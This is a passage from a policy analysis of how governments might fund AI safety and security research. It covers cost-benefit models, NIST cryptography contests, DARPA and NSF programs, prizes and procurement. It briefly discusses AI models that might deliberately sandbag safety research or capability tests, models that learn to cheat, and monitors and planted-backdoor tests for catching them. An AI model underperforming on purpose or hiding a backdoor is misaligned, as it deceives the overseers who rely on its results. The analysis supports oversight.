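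Many flaws also go unrepaired after they are found. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 security flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 629 of the flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The true figure may be higher, since developers don't always announce their repairs. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to a passage by Dario Amodei quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*. A company has good reason to repair its own software, but volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and the companies that depend on them can wait for someone else to pay. Funding these repairs might prevent more break-ins than funding the search for more flaws, though it would be maintenance rather than research.

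Public money also helped make the private proofs possible. Inria, a French public research institute, began the work that became Rocq in the 1980s, and an Australian public research center verified seL4. Neither government could have known that an American company would use such methods with AI decades later. These cases support public funding for verification methods that are still too difficult to sell, such as proofs about the software and hardware of a whole data center.

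### NIST's cryptography competitions and HAWK

NIST has long led security research while leaving most of the work to others. In 1997 it asked the world's cryptographers for a new encryption standard. The entrants published their designs, and competitors and outsiders tried to break them. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design from 15 candidates, but the United States had still led the effort by running a contest that people trusted. The resulting standard, AES, now protects much of the world's internet traffic.

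NIST did worse in 2006, when it was less open and approved a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. Cryptographers soon showed that the design could contain a backdoor, and NIST dropped it after leaks from the NSA in 2013 strengthened their suspicions.

Since 2016, NIST has run similar contests for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers. One candidate was HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

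The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Expert review had missed a serious flaw in HAWK, as it had earlier with SIKE, another candidate. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, after NIST had been considering it for more than four years. The contest had exposed HAWK to attackers before anyone was using it, so no government or company had to replace it.

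NIST could now make attacks by AI models a regular part of its contests. HAWK was one of 14 signature methods that reached the second round in 2024, and attacking all of them at $100,000 each would have cost $1.4 million. That is very little for a standard that might protect communications for decades. A foreign intelligence agency with a similar model could find the same kind of flaw, keep it secret, and wait for everyone to adopt the standard.

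Open contests would suit some AI security problems better than others. Cryptographers can publish a whole design because only the key has to stay secret. NIST could hold an open contest for a common attestation format, or invite manufacturers to submit tamper-resistant cases for rival teams to drill into. A data center's complete defenses would be much harder to test this way, because publishing guard schedules and network plans would help attackers.

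## How much public money the benefits could justify

A $10 billion research program would pay for itself if it prevented $10 billion of damage, and many plausible AI accidents could cost that much. It is much harder to show that research would prevent these accidents. Estimates of what the government should spend therefore range from nothing to more than a tenth of the economy, depending mostly on how much risk a dollar of research removes.

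### Break-even analysis for a $10 billion program

Break-even analysis starts with a program's cost and works out how large its benefit must be. Let *p* be the probability of an AI accident over the next decade, *D* the damage it would do, and *r* the share of that risk that the research would remove. A program that costs *C* is worth the money if

*r* × *p* × *D* ≥ *C*

The expected loss is *p* × *D*, so a 10% chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage is an expected loss of $100 billion. To break even, a $10 billion program would have to remove a tenth of the risk, lowering the chance from 10% to 9%. The table shows the share it would have to remove in other cases.

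| Damage | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | can't break even | 100% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| $10 trillion | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

The losses could also come from many smaller AI accidents rather than a single disaster. If such accidents cost the country $50 billion a year, they would cost $500 billion over ten years, and the program would break even by preventing 2% of those losses.

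Doubling any of the three factors in the formula has the same effect, but people know much less about *r* than about the other two. Past accidents give some idea of the possible damage, and a damage estimate that is wrong by a factor of three still leaves some benefit. If the research fails or companies ignore it, *r* is zero and the program prevents nothing, however large the danger.

The amount worth spending also depends on when the benefits arrive. At a discount rate of 3% a year, avoiding $10 billion of damage ten years from now is worth about $7.4 billion today. A program that costs $10 billion today would have to prevent about $13.4 billion of damage ten years from now to break even.

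A program that pays for itself may still be a poor choice. The Technology Policy Institute told the White House that the government has to weigh any investment to promote AI against other uses of the money. If spending $10 billion on vaccines would save $30 billion, and spending it on AI safety would save $15 billion, the vaccines should come first.

Spending $10 billion over ten years would come to $1 billion a year. Federal AI research funding has stayed at around $3.3 billion a year for four years, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*, and CAISI gets $10 million.

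### RAND's studies and ordinary accidents

RAND used break-even analysis to examine this question in a March 2026 study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. A Society Speaks discussion page, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), describes the study as testing whether such an investment could make sense under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

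Brian Jackson and David Frelinger used similar reasoning in an October 2025 report for RAND. They considered what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI accidents to justify the costs, according to RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* research page. Their scenarios were based on past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters, with damage ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson notes that even the largest of these incidents would fall well short of a national catastrophe.

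In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. AI didn't cause it, but an AI agent with similar access could make a similar mistake. A $10 billion program would have to prevent two accidents of that size to pay for itself.

In his July 2026 paper, Jackson argues that such accidents may become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. For example, a pricing agent might misread a currency, a purchasing agent might order thousands of units at the wrong price, and a payment agent might send the money before anyone checked. This could happen even if each agent had passed its own safety tests.

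Frequent accidents strengthen the economic case for research because the government can justify the spending without assuming a rare disaster. But if Perrow was right, no amount of research will prevent every accident, so some of the money should go to recovering from them.

Spending on research to prevent accidents and spending on backups to limit their damage partly replace each other. If accidents cost $50 billion a year, research that prevented a fifth of them would save $10 billion. But if companies first made better backups that halved the cost of each accident, the same research would save only $5 billion. A study that ignored the backups would overstate the value of the research by a factor of two.

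Jackson also thinks that managing accidents well could help a country overtake a rival that adopted advanced AI first. In a hypothetical case, two countries can each gain $500 billion a year from AI. The first starts two years earlier but loses 30% of its gains to accidents, while the second loses 10%. The first keeps $350 billion a year and the second $450 billion, so the second's total gains catch up nine years after the first began. This result depends on the later country having fewer accidents, and Jackson's scenarios likewise assume the costs rather than estimate them.

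### Jones's $100,000 per person

The largest estimates come from counting the risk that AI kills everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

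Jones, a Stanford economist, then supposes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next two decades. Avoiding that risk would be worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than the annual economic output per person in the United States, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it is $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP. For 340 million Americans, the total would be $1.7 trillion a year, about 500 times what the government spends on non-defense AI research.

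The $100,000 is what each person would pay to remove the whole risk. If spending that much removed only a tenth of the risk, each person would have paid $100,000 for protection worth $10,000.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. But he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. People also had a fair idea that staying at home would reduce their chance of infection, while taxpayers have no such assurance that alignment research will reduce the risk from AI.

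### Jones's model

To allow for how well spending works, Jones builds a model in which people choose between consuming their income and using some of it to reduce the risk. At the best level of spending,

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk and δ is the chance of extinction. The value of a person's remaining life, *v*, is measured in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180. The remaining factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks η is at least 0.01, which gives

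0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

His full model adds two limits. Some of the risk may be impossible to remove, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that people place no value on future generations.

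| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
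| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mainly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones likewise concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered. One percent of GDP is about $290 billion a year.

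These results look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline case, spending 15.8% of consumption a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so people would pay almost three times what the protection was worth to them.

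These figures come from the March 2025 version, which has a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so he includes only a tenth of the cost. With the full cost included and his other baseline values unchanged, the first dollar returns about 42 cents and the best amount to spend is zero.

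In the corrected model, spending is still worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year, and at 10% it is 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates and his view of how well spending works can justify spending on that scale.

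The short formula needs the same correction, which changes its 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $50 billion a year. With the same 1% risk, a large program is therefore justified under the short formula but not under the full model, which supports no spending. The results differ because the formula's constant η makes the first dollars extremely effective, while in the full model they do little. No experiment has shown which is more accurate.

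Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises Jones in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* for taking up the question but points to "huge uncertainty" about the values in the model. Lashkari adds that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. Jones's model is still useful for showing which values a supporter of large spending has to defend.

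### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Break-even analysis shows what must be true for a program to be worthwhile, but not whether it is true. Arguably this only restates the question, but in a form that is easier to argue about. Supporters and opponents have to explain why research would or wouldn't lower the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 10% to 9%. Some cases need no argument. A $10 billion program can't pay for itself by preventing a $100 billion accident that has a 1% chance of happening, because the expected loss is only $1 billion.

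The benefit of reducing extinction risk is harder to estimate. At $10 million each, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $10 billion program would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so supporters of almost any project could claim it would achieve that reduction, and opponents could reply that the project would speed up AI and raise the chance by the same amount.

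Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the present generation, already supports spending much more to reduce catastrophic risks. Some philosophers instead argue for preventing catastrophes mainly because of the vast number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it.

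Their approach keeps the sums from growing without limit, but even $3.4 quadrillion, which counts only people alive today, makes a tiny change in risk look valuable. Jones answers that a 1% risk isn't tiny. That is a fair reply about the size of the danger, but a particular program could still reduce the risk by only three in a million, or not at all.

A more cautious method is to check first whether the program would pay for itself by preventing accidents like past ones. If so, any protection against extinction is an additional benefit. Otherwise, the program's supporters need evidence both that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe and that a catastrophe would be terrible.

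### Whether more money would buy more safety

Research reduces risk only if it produces a method that works and companies then use it. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of finding a useful method, companies apply the method to 40% of their models, and it removes a quarter of the risk from those models. The program then removes 5% of the total risk on average. If it costs $10 billion, it breaks even when the expected loss without the program is $200 billion.

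If every company used the method, the expected loss would need to be only $80 billion to justify the program's cost. A rule that made companies adopt good methods could therefore more than double the value of the research. OpenAI, for example, had monitors but didn't use them in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Competition may also hold back adoption of safety methods. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones describes how an AI lab might justify racing by arguing that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it might be safer than its rivals. A lab that thinks this way will use safety methods that barely slow it down, but perhaps not ones that would put it months behind.

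There is also no good evidence about which rules would work. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures as uncertain. They consulted 24 American experts to find the most promising ones. This is a sensible way to choose what to try, but it doesn't measure how much any rule reduces risk.

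Some research clearly lacks money. Britain's Alignment Project turned down 41 of the projects on its shortlist. If its whole £27 million went to the 60 it funded, the average grant was £450,000, and funding the other 41 at that average would have cost about £18 million more. In the survey of experts by O'Brien and colleagues, 13 research areas scored well, and giving each of them $10 million over two years would cost $65 million a year. These figures suggest that the field could soon use tens of millions of dollars more, but they don't show that it could use $1 billion a year well.

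$1 billion would pay for 2,000 researchers for a year at $500,000 each. There may not be that many people with the right skills, and a program that tried to hire 2,000 at once would spend part of its money raising their pay. Training more people would help, but it would take years.

Computing power is easier to buy. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025, so $1 billion would buy roughly 32,000 of them, not counting buildings and electricity. A shared public cluster of that size would let researchers run some experiments that universities can't run now, including training a model repeatedly to find out how it learns to cheat.

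Money is least useful for getting access to the companies' own models and training records. Even a university with 32,000 chips couldn't find the mistaken rewards in OpenAI's training unless OpenAI let it look. Researchers can study models that anyone can download, and the Atlantic Council reports that the gap between American frontier models and their competitors is narrowing. A downloaded model may be good enough for studying problems that occur in most models, but it won't reveal a fault that one company introduced into its own system.

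A tenfold larger budget might not make the research ten times as productive, because the work also depends on access. A team with money and chips may produce very little without it, and a few evaluators with full access may need only a modest grant.

### AI as a safety researcher

If AI can do much of the work, the shortage of people will matter less. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find real evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, though they are less sure how much this automation will speed up gains in AI's capabilities. They report that AI's abilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity.

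Besides writing code, AI systems are starting to propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little human help, according to Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026).

A badly chosen experiment can waste weeks of computing power, so good judgment saves money. If a model could answer the same questions as the best human experts with half the computing power, $10 million of experiments chosen by the model would achieve as much as $20 million chosen by the experts. A public program could then sensibly spend less on salaries and more on computing power.

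Rapid progress could also be a reason to wait. If models became twice as efficient at research every year, a dollar spent on experiments would go twice as far a year later. But the models that make research cheaper also bring new dangers, and findings that come after a dangerous model can't prevent the harm it has already done. Gan's model of computing power also supports doing safety research early. A program could fund urgent work now and save some of its computing budget for later.

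Foreign Affairs points out that AI does its best research when a machine can check the answer. Software can check every step of a mathematical proof, but it can't as easily check whether a new training method has made a model honest or only taught it to look honest. Automated research may therefore advance faster on formal verification than on the parts of alignment where researchers still disagree about what to measure.

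The AI may also deliberately hold back on safety research, just as Anthropic has warned that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a model could solve 15% of a set of hard research problems but solved only 10% when it knew the work was for safety. Researchers would then need 50% more attempts to get the same amount of safety work done.

The hidden failures could do more damage than the extra cost. A false result from the model showing that a defense didn't work might lead a team to drop a good idea. A public program that relies on AI models to do research will have to pay for checks, such as giving the models some problems whose answers are already known.

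### Starting with a pilot

When nobody knows how well a program will work, a government can do better by spending in stages. Suppose a $10 billion program has a 25% chance of preventing $30 billion of damage and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is $7.5 billion, so committing all the money at once loses $2.5 billion on average.

Now suppose that the first $1 billion is enough to find out whether the approach works. Three times out of four, the government stops and loses $1 billion. One time in four, it spends the remaining $9 billion and comes out $20 billion ahead. The average gain is $4.25 billion, although the research is no better than before.

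The calculation depends on the pilot producing a clear result. A pilot could show whether a monitor catches cheating by agents from several companies, or whether a safety test predicts failures in later use. However long it ran, it couldn't show that the chance of extinction had fallen from 1% to 0.9%, so officials would still have to rely on judgment for that part of the benefit.

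## Ways to pay for the research

An agency that decides to run a pilot must still choose how to pay for it. It can give researchers grants for their own ideas, set targets and pay teams to reach them, or offer a prize for a solution. The best choice depends mostly on whether officials can describe the result they want and tell whether they got it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the administration wants to modernize how the government funds research rather than simply spend more, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*.

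### Ordinary grants

An NSF grant usually starts with a researcher's own idea. Outside scientists review the proposal, and an NSF program officer recommends whether to fund it. These grants suit questions whose answers nobody can specify in advance, such as why a certain way of training makes models cheat. If the first experiment has an unexpected result, the researcher can usually follow it up.

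Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026) describes a typical case. NSF gave a team led by Anita Nikolich at the University of Illinois $896,000 over three years to protect scientists who use AI. Poisoned data or a model with a backdoor can produce a wrong but plausible answer, and virus scanners are unlikely to detect the problem. The team will test standard records of where each model and dataset came from. It will also try out a new job at a supercomputing center, the AI assurance engineer, who will scan models for malicious behavior before a project starts and check how much freedom the project's agents have.

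The grant comes from an NSF program for protecting research computing. It averages about $300,000 a year, which can pay for a small team but not for training large models.

The Pentagon also makes larger grants for basic research. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes one that will pay five universities $7.5 million to combine machine learning with logical rules. The grant will run for five years, which is long enough to train a doctoral student.

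Ordinary grants are slow, and applying for them takes a lot of work. If NSF funded only 7% of proposals, as it expects to under the president's budget request, researchers would write about 14 proposals for each grant. At a month per proposal, they would work for 14 months to win one three-year project. NSF also seldom ends a grant early when results are disappointing, so a bad choice can tie up money for years.

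### Fast grants

NSF has two quicker kinds of grant, which program officers can approve without outside review. EAGER is for untested ideas, and RAPID is for urgent work, such as collecting data after an earthquake. NSF has normally limited EAGER grants to $300,000 over two years and RAPID grants to $200,000 over one year.

Fast grants suit small studies that would lose their value in six months. If a company released a model that behaved strangely in tests, a researcher could use a RAPID grant to study it before the company withdrew it.

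The main evidence for them comes from an earlier NSF program, Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which EAGER and RAPID replaced. Kraprayoon cites an evaluation that tied more than 10% of its projects to transformative results. If one $300,000 grant in ten led to such a result, each result would cost about $3 million, which seems cheap. The evaluation doesn't show that speed made the difference, though, because Kraprayoon doesn't give the equivalent figure for ordinary grants. People may also disagree about what counts as transformative.

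During the Covid-19 pandemic, private donors funded Fast Grants, a program that aimed to answer applicants within 48 hours. Of the recipients it later surveyed, 64% said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant. Recipients have an obvious reason to say so, but their answers still suggest that many good scientists couldn't get money quickly anywhere else.

The drawback is that one official's judgment replaces a panel's. An officer who funds friends, or who doesn't understand interpretability, can waste the money quickly. The grants' small size limits the damage but also rules out most work that needs a lot of computing power.

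### Managed programs

At DARPA, a program usually starts with a program manager who wants to solve a particular problem. The manager sets targets, pays several teams to try different approaches, and tests their work along the way. Teams that fall behind may lose their funding. Managers usually stay three to five years, so they have little time to keep a failing program going.

For example, a manager might pay four teams $1 million each to build a monitor for AI agents. After a year, each monitor would have to catch half of the cheating in a hidden set of tests while raising a false alarm on no more than 1% of honest work. The two best teams would get another $2 million each to reach 80%. The program would cost $8 million, compared with $12 million if all four teams continued.

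In one call for university research, DARPA asked for "quantitative milestones" and offered up to $500,000 over two years. DARPA could then choose to fund a third year for up to another $500,000.

This approach fails when the target is a poor measure of the problem. A team could build a monitor that catches every kind of cheating in the tests but misses a new kind in real use. Targets can also lead researchers to ignore an important finding that doesn't help them pass the next test.

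A target seems feasible for DARPA's CLARA program, launched in February 2026, which aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer derives conclusions from explicit rules. According to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), DARPA thinks companies usually add reasoning tools to a language model as an afterthought, which gives weak assurance. CLARA's teams are supposed to build the two together, so that the system can support its conclusions with proofs that people can follow and computers can produce in a reasonable time. A manager can measure how long a proof takes and check whether it is valid. The program covers much of the same ground as Carchidi's proposal for $1.5 billion of neuro-symbolic research, so Congress could look at CLARA's results before paying for the larger plan.

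Other agencies can also move quickly and fund work in stages. In March 2026, the Energy Department asked for proposals for its Genesis Mission, which uses AI for scientific research, and in July it announced 278 awards. The University of Wisconsin–Madison won five, each worth $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months (UW–Madison). If the other awards were about the same size, the department committed between $139 million and $209 million within about four months. These projects use AI to study subjects such as fusion rather than to make AI safer, but a safety program could work the same way.

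### AI Forge

AI Forge is the federal program closest to what supporters of safety research want. DARPA and NSF launched it in June 2026 and designed it around interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, three subjects that the White House's AI Action Plan prioritized in July 2025. CAISI works closely with both agencies.

AI Forge is a managed program with an unusual structure. It has a forum of universities, AI companies and government agencies, which a nonprofit called Riverside Research runs. The forum's rules are set out in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that operates its website:

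1. Riverside Research invites universities to submit proposals on the program's research challenges.
2. A governing council chooses some of the teams to present their ideas at a pitch day.
3. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
4. The winners have 12 months to do the work, and then demonstrate the results to the council.

DARPA has used pitch days before. At one on AI in biotechnology in December 2024, DARPA (2024) made awards to 42 of 77 presenters and showed that it could sign agreements the same day. AI Forge adds a subcontract negotiation after the pitch. DARPA is apparently worried that this could cause delays, because it asked universities whether they had ever signed such a subcontract within 30 days.

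In its official request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA lists funding of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project and expects to make several awards a year. In the first round, the limit was $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. Computing costs are separate, and researchers get cloud access to computing power and models. According to a Pentagon statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, AI Forge is a $40 million program, but the number of years is not given. If all of that money went to projects at the first-round limit, it would pay for 26, with nothing left for computing.

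Universities are interested. DARPA got nearly 130 responses to its request, and the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions in August. But the rules exclude many useful people. Each university can submit only one proposal per round, so two strong groups at MIT would have to compete for one place. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. National laboratories can't take part, and a nonprofit such as METR couldn't lead a project, although a university might be able to include it as a partner.

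Teams are supposed to release their results under a permissive open-source license, which lets anyone use them. This fits the public-good argument because companies outside the forum also benefit. But a 12-month award is too short to support a new doctoral student, so universities will probably staff the projects with people they already have.

The program also has aims beyond safety. DARPA hypothesizes that the research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads NSF's part of the effort, said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security (NSF). People who want to slow AI down may dislike these aims, though a more reliable military model would still be worth having.

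By December 2026, AI Forge had apparently not announced any awards. The first round had closed by late August, when the forum's website showed no active projects. The forum has since published nine challenges for a second round and added assurance as a fourth research area, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The next schedule was due on October 23, but in late November the home page still listed that date as upcoming.

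It is fairer to time AI Forge from its launch in June, since Britain's Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to naming its winners. But more than 16 months have passed since the White House published its plan, which is slow for a program whose first projects will last only a year. If AI Forge hasn't made awards by spring, its complicated structure will look like a mistake.

### Prizes

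With a prize, the government pays only if a team succeeds. Suppose 20 teams each spend $300,000 trying to win $2 million. The government gets $6 million of work for $2 million, and it doesn't have to guess beforehand which team is best. But the teams together lose $4 million, so most of them need another reason to enter, such as prestige or a product they can sell later. A small university group may not be able to afford to enter.

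Prizes also need a fair way to pick the winner, so they work well for problems where a judge can check the answer and poorly for questions such as what it means for a model to have an aim.

The main proposal for a safety prize is the Reliable AI Research Act. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to start at least one competition in interpretability and one in adversarial robustness within 270 days of the bill becoming law. The department could hire outside organizations to run them and would have to consult NIST and NSF.

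The bill authorizes $10 million for fiscal 2026 through 2030, or $2 million a year for both subjects. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and fiscal 2026 is already over. *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, presents the bill as some of the first significant federal funding for the basic science of AI security. AI Forge, which came later, is four times the size.

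Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced a House version on September 30, 2026, with support from Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026). Both bills will lapse on January 3 unless they become law first.

The robustness prize looks easier to run. Rival teams could attack each model for a month, and the organizers could count how often it broke its rules. The organizers would also have to check that each model still did useful work, since a model could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

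In the interpretability competition, the bill tells officials to consider how far an entry advances "broadly applicable principles" and whether it has practical value. Experts could disagree about both. Organizers could get a clearer answer by training 100 models, hiding a backdoor in half of them, and asking teams to say which ones have it and what triggers it. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization, has run similar tests with NIST. But a method that finds the organizers' backdoors may not find one that a foreign spy has hidden more carefully.

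### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran a much larger competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew where most of the flaws were.

The contest dealt with upfront costs by paying teams in stages. In August 2024, DARPA (2024) gave $2 million to each of the top seven semifinalists, which they could use to prepare for the final a year later. The top three finalists then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA and its health counterpart added $1.4 million for finalists that put their systems to use in critical infrastructure. These prizes total $23.9 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for using their models.

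The systems improved a lot in that year. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

(DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final, so news reports from the time give lower percentages.)

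The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and these were harder to repair. CyberScoop reported that the teams' systems fixed 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. Much of the software that runs computers and networks is written in C, so a buyer should care more about that gap than about the overall score.

DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost per success, which could be proof that a flaw exists, a repair, an assessment of a bug report, or a combination of these. It is therefore not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws. This figure is higher partly because the teams were all looking for the same flaws. Even $5,000 is cheap for a serious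 flaw, but it doesn't include the prizes or the two years of engineering.

All seven finalists agreed to make their systems open source, giving the public access to more than the winning system. A later analysis of the contest, *SoK* (2026), examines more than the scores and finds technical advances as well as limitations that researchers still need to solve.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. By late 2026, Anthropic's models had found thousands of flaws in open-source software, and the companies had good commercial reasons to build models that could find them. The contest may have brought the technology forward by a year or so, which would be valuable if defenders used that time. The extra $1.4 million was probably a good choice for this reason. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reports that teams could get it only by showing that they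 had deployed their systems.

### Contracts for independent teams

Some problems need 20 engineers working together for several years. Most grants are too small for that, and university researchers get little credit for building reliable equipment. A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit for such problems that hires a full-time team to build one thing, publishes it, and then closes or hands the work over. The Lean FRO, for example, started in 2023 with a planned life of five years. It develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

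Kraprayoon suggests such organizations for problems with clear technical milestones, and gives the example of secure computing clusters for training large models. The government could pay for one with an other transaction agreement. It might pay $2 million when the team has a working design for a tamper-detecting case, and another $3 million after an outside laboratory has spent a month trying to open the case without setting off its sensors.

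NSF's X-Labs program will show whether the government can do this on a large scale. It will spend $1.5 billion over ten years on independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, according to New Space Economy's *NSF Launches $1.5 Billion X-Labs Initiative to Accelerate Breakthrough Science* (2026). A team can get up to $1.5 million for planning and then up to $50 million a year, both through other transaction agreements, ExecutiveGov reports. NSF expects the teams to make decisions "in days not weeks" and to control their own hiring, partnerships and budgets. The program's budget averages $150 million a year, which could support three teams at the $50 million maximum. Its first subjects are scientific instruments and quantum technology, so AI safety researchers will have to wait for a later round or persuade another agency to copy the program.

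The flexibility is also a risk, because a small agency may negotiate badly with a company that knows far more about the technology. If the milestones are too easy, the government pays for work that isn't useful, and if they are too hard, good teams won't sign. A focused organization is also a poor choice for a question like how to align superintelligent AI, because nobody can say in advance what the team should build within five years.

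### Promising to buy the result

In an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product if somebody invents it. For example, Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a sealed device for storing and running models. Suppose a company would have to spend $200 million to develop the module and $100,000 to make each unit. If the government promised to buy 2,000 units at $250,000 each, the company would receive $500 million, spend $400 million and make a profit of $100 million. Taxpayers would pay nothing if every company failed.

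The best-known example is a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy it for poor countries, and manufacturers began supplying it the next year. The vaccine already existed in rich countries, so the promise mainly paid for more production and lower prices. This example is weaker evidence that a promise can lead to a new invention.

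The government would have to specify the product years in advance. A device that met the 2027 specification might fail against the attackers of 2031, and the government would still have to buy it. Companies would also have to trust Congress to provide the money when it was due. Congress handled this problem in 2004 by setting aside $5.6 billion for vaccines and drugs against biological and other attacks. It could do the same for secure hardware, but someone would first have to build a prototype to show that the device is possible.

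### A consortium and a fellowship

Kraprayoon's central proposal is a research consortium in which publicly funded researchers would work on problems that keep AI companies from selling to banks, hospitals and other cautious customers. The companies would contribute computing power and model access. They would see the results early and keep the commercial rights, and the government could use the results for any of its own purposes.

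AI Forge already does some of this, but its approach is open source. That spreads the benefits further but gives a company less reason to contribute something valuable. Kraprayoon's approach might attract larger contributions, though a startup outside the consortium might have to pay for methods that taxpayers helped to develop. A compromise would be to open the results to everyone after a year. Either way, a consortium suits problems that several companies share, but not research that might embarrass them.

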